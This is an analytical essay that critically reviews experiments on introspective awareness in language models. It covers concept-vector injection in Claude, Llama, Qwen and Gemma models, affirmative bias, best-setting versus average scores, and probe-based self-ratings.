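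The intervals also assume that Lindsey chose the setting before seeing the results, but he compared the models at whichever layer and strength gave each its highest score. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be above the true rate. If he had tried ten layers at the four strengths, and a model's true success rate was 5% at all 40 settings, its best score would typically be six in 50, or 12%. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because many settings have a true rate near zero and only a few could plausibly give the best score.

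This bias can't easily explain why the Opus models lead, because it applies to all nine models and, in relative terms, helps the weak ones most. The "concept of your choice" prompt gives a partial check for Opus 4.1, since its 18% is close to the original 20%. If Lindsey ran that test at the setting he had already chosen, the new trials would not have the same bias.

Choosing the best setting weakens the evidence more for the other models. In the experiment on inserted words, suppose a model disowned the word 80% of the time, injection had no effect, and Lindsey tried about 50 settings with 50 trials each. The largest fall in that rate would still tend to be around ten percentage points by chance alone. A small effect in an older model is therefore weak evidence of an early form of the ability. In the experiment on telling concepts from text, a model that only guessed would typically reach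 about 20% at one of 50 settings, so 20% is a fairer baseline than 10% for a best score.

A grid of settings can also miss a model's best setting. Performance in Opus 4.1 peaked sharply at one layer, and each strength Lindsey tried was double the previous one. If another model had an equally narrow peak between two tested layers, its best measured score would be too low. Averaging scores over all settings would avoid the upward bias, but it would penalise a model that works well only in a narrow range, as Opus 4.1 does. Reporting both the best and average scores would be more informative than reporting either alone.

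### Scale, post-training and the ranking

The cause of the gap would be uncertain even if its size were known. The three Claude 3 models are the only complete set of tiers from one generation, so the comparison has no long series of models that differ mainly in size. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 are perhaps the most useful pair because Anthropic released them on the same day, so release date can't explain why Opus 4 did better at noticing injections. But the two models differ in capability and possibly in training as well as in size, and a single pair can't show the shape of a trend.

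Lindsey describes the set of models as "not well-controlled" because they differ in many ways, and says it is unclear whether the differences in performance come from pretraining, post-training or both. He suggests more broadly that introspection may emerge alongside other improvements, but he bases this mainly on the two strongest models.

The helpful-only variants show that post-training affects the ranking, so the ranking of the public models can't be read as a ranking of their pretrained networks. The three variants that had significantly more hits than false alarms were all of older models, namely Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3. Some of the others had high false-alarm rates. The variant of Opus 4 sometimes claimed to detect a thought when Lindsey had injected nothing, and the words it named most often were "apple" and "elephant". The public version of Opus 4 has the same pretrained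 network, yet it gave no false alarms and was one of the two best models in the study.

Some older public models were reluctant to take part, so the later ones may have differed from them mainly in how readily they answered. Lindsey suggests that briefly training every model to introspect might remove such differences. If Opus 4 and 4.1 still led by as much after the same training, that would be better evidence that they can do something the others can't.

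His summary score, the rate of correct identification minus the false-alarm rate, can also understate detection. An injection trial counts only if the model names the right concept, while any claim to notice something on a sham trial counts as a false alarm. Suppose a model says that it notices a thought on 80% of injection trials and 50% of sham trials, and names the right concept on 40% of injection trials. Its summary score is 40 − 50, or minus ten points, even though it distinguishes the two kinds of trial with a d′ of about 0.8.

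This matters most for the base models, which generally had fairly high false-alarm rates and never had a summary score above zero. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to eliciting strong introspective awareness, and Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found that detection was strongest in models acting as a post-trained assistant. But a base model could have some ability to detect injections and still score zero or below if it says "yes" too readily and names concepts badly. Post-training could therefore have made an existing ability usable rather than creating it. To find out, Lindsey would need to compare how often each base model claims to notice something with and without an injection, regardless of whether it names the right concept.

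The 20% figure is also not an upper limit on what Opus 4.1 can do. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because the models had not been trained on the task and had to do all the introspection in a single forward pass (one run through the layers).

### Claude models released after Opus 4.1

The simplest check on the apparent jump would be to run the same test on newer models. If the ability had been rising steeply, later models should score higher still, but if the jump came from a one-off change in post-training, they might score the same or lower. Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable detection rate for any Claude model released after Opus 4.1.

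The closest it has come is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked the main results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found an activation pattern that makes the model more likely to say the word later. They use the name J-space for the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these patterns. They then adapted Lindsey's question about injected thoughts, but wrote the start of the reply themselves, including the claim to have detected an injected thought, so the model only had to name it. When nothing was injected, its most likely answer was "elephant", which was also the answer in many of the Opus 4 variant's false alarms. When they injected a pattern from the J-space, the model named the right concept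 on most trials.

"Most trials" and 20% measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence of improvement. A model that answers "no" to Lindsey's question fails his test, but in this experiment someone else has already written the "yes" for it. The result measures identification, not how often Sonnet 4.5 would notice an injection unprompted. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the experiment without mentioning the prewritten claim, so a reader could easily mistake it for a detection result.

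Some of the gap between the Opus models and the rest could come from the concept vectors used to test them. The same researchers made vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the typical vector's variance, but when injected alone, it led the model to name the concept nearly as often as the pure J-space patterns did. The outside part had little effect even at strengths several times higher. If the method captures more of the inside part in some Claude models than in others, the same injection strength is an easier test for those models.

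The researchers tested deliberate control in newer models by telling them to think about something, or to do a sum silently, while copying an unrelated sentence. They then checked whether the target word became the strongest J-space pattern at any point. It did on a substantial share of trials, and the share tended to rise with model size. Lindsey had found that older, less capable models usually showed the larger gap between "think" and "don't think". Both findings can be true because the first counts how often a word comes top after an instruction to think about it, while the second measures the difference between two instructions. But the first suggests that control improves in more capable models, and the second suggests the opposite.

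Shiller argues that simpler explanations can account for much of what looks like introspection in open models, and that researchers with access to closed models now have to show that theirs are different. To look for a threshold, Anthropic could start by running Lindsey's original test on its newer models, with more trials and separate scores for detection and identification. Anthropic also knows the sizes of its models, which outsiders need to plot the results against scale.

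## Open models of increasing size

Meta publishes the sizes of its Llama models, and anyone can download the models and inject concepts into them. In December 2025, Ely Hahami, Lavik Jain and Ishaan Sinha of Harvard ran Lindsey's test on Llama 3.1 8B. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, their paper, reports that this small model detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials, the same rate as Opus 4.1.

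If noticing an injection required the scale of a frontier model, an 8B model should have failed. But its success depended heavily on how the researchers asked. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, gives the model's best scores on other versions of the question:

| Task | Chance | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the injected concept from a list of ten | 10% | 18.2% |
| Two-way choice | 50% | 55.6% |
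| Two-way question with a generated answer | 50% | 60% |
| Judge the injection strength on a four-point scale | 25% | 70% |

The first three scores are not far above chance, and part of the margin may come from reporting the best result. Oddly, the model named the concept without options about as often as it picked it from a list of ten, which should be much easier for a model that can identify the concept. One explanation is that the injection, which continues through the reply in Lindsey's procedure, pushed the concept's word into the text without the model detecting the concept. The model did far better at judging injection strength, perhaps because that requires only some measure of how disturbed its activations are, without identifying the concept.

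*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, reports no successes in 400 injection trials on a model from the same family with 50 times as many parameters. At low strengths, the replies made sense but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths the model named the concept in the middle of nonsense. Each of the five strengths had 80 trials, so a success rate of up to about 4% at any one of them is still possible. The experiment used only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and a compressed version of the model, and either could have lowered the success rate. Even so, a drop from 20% at 8B to zero at 405B is the opposite of what we would expect if the ability appeared above a certain size.

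### Affirmative bias in the 8B model

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, returned to the 8B model and checked whether its "yes" answers meant anything. They asked whether it detected an injected thought at a particular sentence, and measured how far the injection moved the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no":

Δ = [logit(yes) − logit(no)] with injection − [logit(yes) − logit(no)] without injection.

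They then made the same injections while asking factual questions whose answer is plainly no, as Lindsey had done with Opus 4.1. If the injections only biased the model toward saying yes, Δ would be the same for both kinds of question.

The shift was nearly the same for both. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two values of Δ had a correlation of 0.999, and they were also close in size, with an average difference of 0.006 logits. The paper's appendix reports the same correlation for a different set of layers and strengths and describes it as evidence against affirmative bias. That interpretation can't be right, because a model without the bias would have shown little shift on the factual questions.

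This result also weakens the earlier 20% figure, since a "yes" from the 8B model is no evidence that it noticed anything. The effect on Lindsey's results is less clear. Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often to factual questions under injection, but Lindsey counted answers rather than measuring logits. *Introspection or entropy?*, another forum post, points out that a large shift in the logits can leave the answers unchanged.

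For example, suppose the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" starts at −5 on the question about injected thoughts and at −12 on the factual question, and an injection adds 6 to both. If the model must answer "yes" or "no", its probability of saying "yes" rises from 0.7% to 73% on the first question but only to about 0.2% on the second. An experimenter who only counted answers would find no bias toward "yes", even though that bias caused the entire increase on the first question. Anthropic could check for this by measuring the logits in Opus 4.1.

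*Introspection or entropy?* reports a version of the factual-question test on 14 open models from five families. On average, injection shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts by 0.013 logits more than answers to the factual questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.16. But the extra shift varied widely between models and did not follow the order of size. It was +4.1 logits in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, +3.3 in Llama 3B, and −2.8 in both OLMo 7B and Qwen 32B.

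Some of the differences may come from the questions themselves. Injection tended to shrink the gap between "yes" and "no". Confident "no" answers moved towards "yes", while answers to questions with an obvious "yes", such as whether the Earth is round, generally moved towards "no". A model that starts out more certain about the Earth than about injected thoughts will therefore show a larger shift on the factual question, whether or not it has any self-monitoring.

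Affirmative bias doesn't fully explain the results in the largest open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with controls that separate layers where injection raises "yes" answers in general from layers where it specifically affects answers to the question about injected thoughts. They found both kinds. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably name the injected concept. This may be why the 405B model scored zero in the other experiment, which gave no credit for detection without identification.

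### Two tasks without a yes-or-no answer

Hahami and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with two tasks. In *sentence localization*, the model reads several numbered sentences, and the researchers inject a concept only at the tokens of one sentence. They tell the model that one sentence contains an injected thought and ask which. The sentence number with the highest logit counts as its answer. They repeat the trial with the injection in each of the other sentences. With N sentences, random guessing would be right 1/N of the time.

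In *strength comparison*, the model reads two sentences with the same concept injected into both at different strengths, such as 7 and 3. It has to identify the stronger injection, and guessing scores 50%. The researchers then swap the strengths and ask again.

Affirmative bias can't help with either task because "yes" is not one of the answers. If an injection raises the logits of all the sentence numbers equally, their ranking doesn't change. A preference for a particular position doesn't help either, because a model that always answers "Sentence 1" is right exactly once in N trials on the first task and once in every pair on the second.

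The new tasks are less demanding than Lindsey's in one respect, because the researchers tell the model in the prompt that there is an injection. In the localization template, they also write the start of the reply, "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and the model only supplies the number. A model could localize injections perfectly and still be unable to tell an injection trial from a sham trial.

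### Best-setting and average scores

Hahami and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters at every third layer and at several strengths. They summarised the results by the best score at any setting and by the average over all settings. The first two columns of scores come from the ten-sentence version, and the third comes from a separate five-sentence test.

| Model | Best setting, ten sentences | Average, ten sentences | Best setting, five sentences |
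|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 15.4% | 9.6% | 20% or less |
| Llama 3B | 100% | 14.4% | about 65% |
| Llama 8B | 100% | 16.8% | about 88% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% | 20% |

With ten sentences, localization seems to appear suddenly with scale when measured by best-setting scores, but gradually when measured by averages. In the best setting, the 1B model is close to guessing and the 3B model is perfect, which leaves the 8B model no room to improve. The average scores rise from chance by only a few points with each increase in model size.

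The two summaries differ because most settings don't work. Testing every third layer at four strengths gives 24 settings for the 1B model, 40 for the 3B and 44 for the 8B. If each model scored 100% at its good settings and at chance at all the others, an average of 14.4% would correspond to about two good settings out of 40, and 16.8% to about three out of 44. The real models probably have a larger number of partly successful settings, but in this simplified case, going from no good settings to two raises the best score from near chance to 100%, and adding a third doesn't change it.

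A best score exaggerates a jump because it rises sharply when the first setting works and changes little when others start working too. It can also be too high because the best result may be partly luck, as in Lindsey's comparison, but that matters little here. The evaluation used 50 concepts with ten trials each, or 500 trials per setting. If those trials are independent, a model that only guessed would typically score about 13% at the best of 24 settings. The 1B model scored slightly higher, at 15.4%, so it may already have had a slight ability.

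An average, by contrast, can understate a model's ability. A model that always finds the right sentence at two settings can do something that the 1B model can't, but an average of 14.4% makes it look barely better than chance. The average also depends on which settings the researchers include. The five-sentence test added strengths of 50 and 250. If the ten-sentence test had included them too, and the 3B model had guessed at both, its average would have fallen from 14.4% to 12.9%. It would be more informative to report the share of settings at which a model clearly beats chance, and its accuracy on new concepts at a setting chosen beforehand.

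The five-sentence results are also best-setting scores, but they rise in two steps, from 20% or less to about 65% and then to about 88%. The ten-sentence test should be harder, yet the 3B and 8B models both scored 100% on it. The two tests did use different concepts. The five-sentence scores average over 1,000 concept vectors, half for concrete nouns and half for abstract ideas, while the ten-sentence scores use the 50 concepts held back from training. Hahami and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. If the five-sentence results are more reliable, the 3B model was only a little over halfway from guessing to perfect, and even the best-setting scores don't show a complete jump.

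The average scores for strength comparison are harder still to interpret. The three Llama models scored 30.2%, 41.6% and 44.1%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Because the researchers swap the strengths, neither random guessing nor a fixed preference can bring the expected score below 50%. Unless there was a scoring error, the models must often have picked the sentence with the weaker injection. A model that always did so would score zero even though it could tell the two apart perfectly.

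The 3B and 8B models also reached 100% at their best settings, so they must have done much worse than 50% at others, and the average combines the two. The rise from 30.2% to 44.1% could therefore mean that larger models are less often systematically wrong, rather than more sensitive to strength. The results also call for some caution because the paper's tables give different average strength-comparison scores for an 8B model trained on random noise, 44.1% in one and 10% in another.

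Hahami and colleagues report only best-setting scores for Google's Gemma 4 models. On strength comparison with abstract concepts, the 2B, 4B and 26B models scored about 85%, 90% and 95%. All three are already far above chance, and there is no average to compare with this apparent gentle rise. The 26B model uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for any one token, no more than the 4B model, so something other than computation per token would have to account for the last five points.

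### Training the 1B model to localize injections

The 1B model's failure could mean that it is too small for the task, or that nothing in its training taught it to report this kind of information. To find out which, Hahami and colleagues trained the Llama models on sentence localization. Each training example had ten sentences with a concept injected into one of them, and the training rewarded the model for giving a high probability to that sentence's number. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones. Each pass through the data covered only 1,000 examples, and they made at most three passes.

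After training with concept vectors, the 1B model's average score on concepts outside the training set rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, and its best score rose from 15.4% to 100%. General ability hardly changed. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 49.1% to 46.7%, and its score on a test of common-sense reasoning stayed about the same. Training with random noise in place of concept vectors raised the average only to 14.9%. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports a similar gain from fine-tuning a 7B model on Lindsey's original task.

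A network with one billion parameters is therefore large enough to locate an injection. Any threshold between 1B and 3B would reflect what ordinary training happens to produce at those sizes, not what networks of those sizes can compute. Hahami and colleagues go further and say that training "unlocks" a capacity the model already had. The results are equally consistent with training having created the skill, and the 1B model's scores beforehand give little sign that the capacity was already there.

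There is also less evidence that the training taught the model something general. Hahami and colleagues point to strength comparison, a task the 1B model had never practised, where its average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. The new average is only just above guessing, but the best score reached 100%, so the skill carried over at some settings.

After training, the order of the three models reversed. The 3B model's average on localization rose to 34.7% and the 8B model's to 28.3%, both well below the 1B model's 60.6%. The choice of training layers may have contributed to this gap, so the results don't establish that smaller models learn the task better. According to the appendix, the training injections came at six layers, from 0 to 15. Those are all the layers at which the researchers tested the 1B model, but only about half of the layers at which they tested the larger two. If they used the same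 six layers to train every model, the larger ones were tested at many layers where they had not been trained, which would have lowered their averages.

### Three sizes and six

If size made no difference, scores from three model sizes would rise with size one time in six by chance, and would do so in both of two families one time in 36. The best scores in Llama and Gemma are therefore fair evidence that larger models tend to do better, although Hahami and colleagues note exceptions to the trend.

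Any jump in Llama's best score lies between 1B and 3B, and there is no Llama model between those sizes to show whether the rise is sudden or gradual but steep. The conclusion that 1B models fail rests on a single model, because the smallest Gemma has 2 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues found that small networks of the same size could succeed or fail depending on their random seed, so a second 1B model might have given a different result. The Llama models also differ in version, since the 8B model is from Llama 3.1 and the other two are from Llama 3.2.

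Two independent experimenters tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Introspection at Scale* covers 24,600 trials with four concepts, at several layers and strengths. It reports the success rate on injection trials minus the failure rate on sham trials. *Same size, different mind* covers 216 injection trials per model with six concepts, at one layer and one strength. Both used a language model to grade the replies.

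| Qwen2.5 model | *Introspection at Scale*: success rate minus sham failure rate | *Same size, different mind*: reports an injected thought | *Same size, different mind*: names it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −34.8 points | 13.0% | 0% |
| 1.5B | −12.8 points | 2.3% | 0% |
| 3B | 28.4 points | 17.6% | 0% |
| 7B | 31.3 points | 30.6% | 0% |
| 14B | 41.1 points | 2.3% | 0% |
| 32B | −48.8 points | 47.2% | 0% |

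Among the 1.5B, 3B and 14B models in the first experiment, an ability seems to appear at 3B and keep growing. The 32B model breaks this pattern because of how the experimenter counted refusals. It often replied that, as an AI, it had no thoughts or feelings to report. The grading counted this reply as a failure even on sham trials, where a model should get credit for not claiming to notice anything. About 65% of the model's sham trials ended this way. If these refusals count as "no", the model has a hit rate of 15.9% and a false-alarm rate below 1%, and its score rises from −49 to about +15 points.

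Refusals also affect the apparent starting point. The 1.5B model refused on about a fifth of trials, and leaving these out changes its score from −12.8 to +13.2. From 1.5B to 14B, the scores are then about 13, 28, 31 and 41, a fairly steady rise rather than an ability switching on at 3B. The 32B model scores 20 when its refusals are left out, still below the 14B model. *Introspection at Scale* concludes that the ability grows all the way to 32B, but this relies on a version trained for programming, which never refused and scored 58.5. That version differs from the smaller models in its training as well as its size.

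From 3B to 14B, the choice of concept also affected the score more than model size did. Averaged over the 3B, 7B and 14B models, the score was 66 points for "silence" and 17 for "ocean", while the 3B and 14B models differed by only 13 points. With only four concepts, replacing one could noticeably change the height of the curve, and perhaps its shape.

In *Same size, different mind*, none of the six models named any concept correctly, so accuracy showed no trend with size. How often they reported an injected thought varied widely, but not in line with size. The 32B model reported one on 47% of injection trials and never on sham trials, so it may have detected the injections without identifying the concepts. Affirmative bias could also explain this result, because the experiment had no factual questions to test for it.

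The injection strength may explain some of the zeros. In a first attempt, the experimenter used injections roughly 4 to 18 times weaker than Lindsey's, and every model scored zero, including a coding version of the 32B model in which others had reported the effect. At the corrected strength, that version named the concept in five of 216 trials, while the six ordinary models still scored zero. But the second attempt used only one setting. If settings that work are as rare as they seem to be for sentence localization in the 3B Llama, testing only one could easily miss them, and the best layer and strength may differ between model sizes.

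## Graded readings beneath the yes-or-no answer

In *Same size, different mind*, the coding version of Qwen2.5 32B rarely named an injected concept. But an injection may raise the probability of "yes" without changing the answer, and Kulveit and colleagues looked for this effect in the same model.

### Separating the injection from the question

As a language model processes text, it stores some of its results for each token in a cache, which its attention heads use when processing later tokens. Kulveit and colleagues injected concepts only while the model was filling the first part of this cache.

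In the opening exchange, a researcher explains the experiment and the model gives a short, fixed reply. While the model reads this exchange, the experimenters add a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers. They then remove the vector and ask, in a new message, whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message. They begin the model's answer with "The answer is" and record the probability that the next token is "yes".

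The injection stops before the question, unlike in Lindsey's procedure, so it can't act on the answer directly. The text is also the same with or without the injection, so any difference in the probability of "yes" must come from what the injection left in the cache.

With no further help, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one, averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each concept's vector. An experimenter who counted answers would need about 39,000 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In a forum post about the work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues argue that even a small shift is meaningful if it depends on the injection, because some part of the network must be responding to the injection while other parts keep the answer at "no".

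### More than a looser criterion

The shift became much larger when the prompt included a document on AI introspection. The document explains how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document in the prompt, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%.

A document like this could simply make the model readier to say "yes". If we treat the probabilities as false-alarm and hit rates, we can check this with d′, which separates sensitivity from willingness to say "yes":

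- without the document, d′ = z(0.003) − z(0.002) = −2.75 + 2.88 = 0.13;
- with the document, d′ = z(0.399) − z(0.008) = −0.26 + 2.41 = 2.15.

If the document had only loosened the criterion, d′ would have stayed at 0.13, and the hit rate at a 0.8% false-alarm rate would have been about 1.1% rather than 39.9%.

The d′ calculation assumes that the internal evidence varies from trial to trial, but with a fixed prompt every sham trial produces the same activations, so there is no spread of evidence to measure. The probability of "yes" is the rate at which the model would say "yes" if it answered many times from the same state. The average over concepts could also hide large differences between them. An injection that raised the probability to 90% for four of the nine concepts and left the other five near zero would give an average of about 40%. Because the rates are so low, rounding alone could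 put the first d′ anywhere from 0 to about 0.27.

Even so, the model distinguished the two kinds of trial better with the document. Injection raised the log-odds of "yes", a measure that doesn't assume bell curves, by about 0.4 without the document and 4.4 with it.

It is less certain that the shift is specific to the question about injected thoughts. Kulveit and colleagues asked control questions with obvious answers, and injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. But as in the tests of Opus 4.1, answers that start out nearly certain can hide a general push towards "yes". On four questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points.

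A control that keeps the original question avoids the problem of different starting points. When the experimenters replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same size, the probability of "yes" rose by an average of only 0.24 points over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. The model was therefore not responding to just any disturbance of that size.

### Signals that fade before the last layer

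To see where the signal arises, Kulveit and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Although the injection ended at layer 42, the probability of "yes" did not respond until about layer 48. The difference between injection and sham trials was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability approached 100% on injection trials. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

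Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's question and kept the injection going throughout the reply. Depending on the injected layer, the share of coherent replies that reported noticing something ranged from 4% to 54% for Qwen and from 4% to 32% for Llama. There were no false alarms in 30 sham trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama.

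The trials on which the models said "no" are more informative, because a yes-or-no score treats them as if there had been no injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" on these trials were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on sham trials, and they fell again in the late layers. The paper's appendix gives an increase of a million to a trillion times, so the size is unclear, but both sets of figures show an increase. On factual questions whose answer is no, injection tended to lower the odds of "yes".

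Those factual questions don't rule out a narrower bias. Lederman and Mahowald also showed the models a transcript of the experiment and asked whether the *other* model in it had received an injection. The models had no evidence about this, yet when the experimenters injected a concept into them, at many layers they said "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves. Even at a layer where Qwen said "yes" much more often about itself, on 29% of trials it claimed to feel that it had hands after the researcher had said this was possible. The same readiness to accept unusual claims could explain part of the raised odds in the middle layers.

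Logit lens readings are also hard to interpret because intermediate layers never have to produce a word. A high probability of "yes" at layer 60 may be an answer that later layers suppress, or a by-product of a computation that those layers complete. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that post-training, pretraining or the unfamiliarity of the question could cause the decline in later layers, but they did not test these explanations.

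Two models could have equally strong signals in their middle layers and differ only in how much of the signal reaches the output. A yes-or-no test would then show the ability in only one of them. vgel and colleagues suggest that the 20% Lindsey reported for Claude may be a lower bound on the signal inside the model.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

The Qwen coding model mostly failed when asked to name the concept without a list of options. It did better when Kulveit and colleagues gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts, plus "no injection", and asked for a number. They shuffled the list five times for each injection and averaged the results, so a preference for a particular number could not help.

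They scored the answers by mutual information, which measures how much an answer reduces the uncertainty about which concept they had injected. If p(i, j) is the probability that they inject concept i and the model picks concept j, then

I = Σ p(i, j) · log₂[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))].

Answers that are unrelated to the injection give 0 bits. Perfect answers give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

Without the document, the mutual information was 0.61 bits, even though the probability of "yes" had hardly moved. With the document, it rose to 1.05 bits, and the highest value for any prompt was 1.66 bits. These figures come from layer 62, near the signal's peak, rather than from the model's final output.

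They also depend heavily on a few concepts. With the document, the model picked "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, and "truth" 95.6% of the time. Its accuracy on the other seven averaged about 10%, no better than guessing. "Programming" and "truth" were also its most common wrong answers. Mutual information can still be well above zero, because consistent mistakes also raise it. For example, if a model always answers "truth" when the injected concept is "death", the answer is wrong but still narrows down what was in the model's activations.

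Lederman and Mahowald doubt that results of this kind show recognition. A trace of "programming" in the cache could make the matching list item more likely even if the model did not detect that the trace had been inserted. Kulveit and colleagues accept this point. They describe their result as reporting on an intervention and do not claim that the model monitors its own states. Yes-or-no detection was no better than chance with the prompt that gave the highest mutual information.

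The larger models show the opposite pattern, in that they can detect an injection without identifying the concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts and collected 4,733 replies in which Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection but named the wrong concept. About 75% of these named "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. The models' wrong answers were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things regardless of the injected concept, whereas partial access to the concept should have produced mistakes related to it.

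Two further experiments on Qwen support the idea that it detects a disturbance first and identifies the concept later, if at all. When the experimenters stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, the model claimed detection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. In a separate analysis, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The continuing injection may have gradually steered the text towards the concept.

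A score that requires both detection and identification could therefore rise from one model to the next simply because injections steer the newer model's replies more effectively.

### How the prompt changes the ranking of models

Kulveit and colleagues tried 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background text. They measured accuracy as the average of the probability of "yes" on injection trials and "no" on sham trials, so guessing gives 50%. The 32B coding model's accuracy was 50.1% with a correct description and no background text. It was 84% when they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and used meaningless Latin as the background text. The vague question is an easier test of self-monitoring, since an injected concept could become salient without the model detecting anything about its own state.

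They repeated the experiment on two larger models. The table gives accuracy for the correct description, with and without the explanatory document, and the highest mutual information for any prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, no document | Accuracy, with document | Highest mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% | 1.66 bits |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% | 1.19 bits |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% | 0.92 bits |

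The same document made detection more accurate in both Qwen models and less accurate in Llama, which went from the most accurate of the three to the least. The document raised Llama's false-alarm rate to 97%. Since Llama's accuracy was 37.9%, its hit rate must have been about 73%, which gives a d′ of about −1.3. The injection still affected Llama's answer, but it made "yes" less likely.

Any comparison by size therefore depends on the prompt and the score. From Qwen 32B to 72B, accuracy improves by 5 points without the document and by 19 with it, while the best mutual information falls. The 32B model is also a version trained for programming, so the two models differ in more than size. A researcher who tested only the prompt without the document could conclude that neither Qwen model detects injections. Singh and colleagues reported that Qwen 72B showed no such effect in their setup, but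 in this experiment its accuracy was between 79% and 94% with each of the five background texts.

Across the 24 prompts, detection and mutual information had a correlation of 0.68 in the 32B model but no significant correlation in either larger model, so one score can't substitute for the other when comparing model sizes.

### Ratings from 0 to 9

Another way to get a graded self-report is to ask the model for a number instead of a yes or no. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, had small models hold ordinary ten-turn conversations and then rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. To check the ratings against an independent measure, they found a direction in activation space for each state. The direction for happiness, for example, separates replies written under instructions to be happy from replies written under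 instructions to be sad. A model's probe score is the position of its activations along this direction. The score describes the activations and doesn't show whether the model has feelings.

The printed numbers contained little information. Llama 3.2 3B used between 1.1 and 3.9 different digits per conversation turn on average, depending on the state, and sometimes gave the same digit every time. The researchers therefore calculated an expected rating from the probabilities of all ten digits:

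expected rating = Σ i · P(i), for i from 0 to 9.

A model that gives a rating of 7 a 60% probability and a rating of 8 a 40% probability will print 7 if it always chooses the most likely token, but its expected rating is 7.4. If the probabilities change to 90% and 10%, it still prints 7, but its expected rating falls to 7.1.

In the first version of the study, this expected rating tracked the probe score of the reply before the question, and for two of the four states, happiness and interest, it did so more closely in larger models. In Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the probe score accounted for 26%, 45% and 90% of the variation in happiness ratings, and 5%, 66% and 93% of the variation in interest ratings. For focus and impulsivity, it accounted for almost none of the variation in the 8B model.

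The average over states rose from 12% to 37% to 61%, but it excluded two combinations of model and state in which pushing the activations towards one end of the scale moved the rating towards the other. The probe may have been poor in those cases, which is a reason to exclude them, but they may also have been genuine failures of self-report. Including them gives averages of 9%, 37% and 46%, which reduces the last increase from 24 percentage points to 9.

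A revised version, titled *Don't Ask*, reports different results. Martorell and Bianchi tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and read the probe at several points, including during the reply before the question and at the start of the answer. They also adjusted for turn number, because ratings and probe scores can both drift as a conversation goes on. Probe scores from before the question accounted for only 1.0% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and scores from after it for 8.4%.

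Asking a model about its state changes that state. A question about the model's mood typically moved the probe score by 3.1 standard deviations, and questions about the length or formality of a reply moved it by similar amounts in the same direction. Llama 8B's interest rating was 0.11 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of probe score measured before the question, and 0.88 higher for each measured after it. A match comparable to the near-perfect one in the first version therefore appears only when the probe score is measured after the question.

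An intervention on the 3B model leads to the same conclusion. Changing the activations before the question barely affected three of the four ratings, although it moved the probe score by many times its normal range. Changing them from the question onwards had at least 68% of the effect of changing them throughout. The ratings depend causally on activations, but mostly on those that arise once the question is asked.

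The ratings are not very specific either. In nine of 32 combinations of model and state, the rating was most strongly associated with the matching probe, and random matching would give eight. In Llama 3B, the focus rating was much more strongly associated with the happiness probe (0.67) than with the focus probe (0.03).

Averaging the published associations over the four states gives the following trends with size:

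| Model | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3B | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 8B | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 1B | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Neither family shows a significant trend with size before the question. After the question, the line fitted to the Llama models slopes upwards, but the 3B model has the highest average, and Gemma shows no trend. The strong growth with size in the first version supports neither a smooth rise nor a threshold in reporting on the state before the question.

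### What a continuous measure needs

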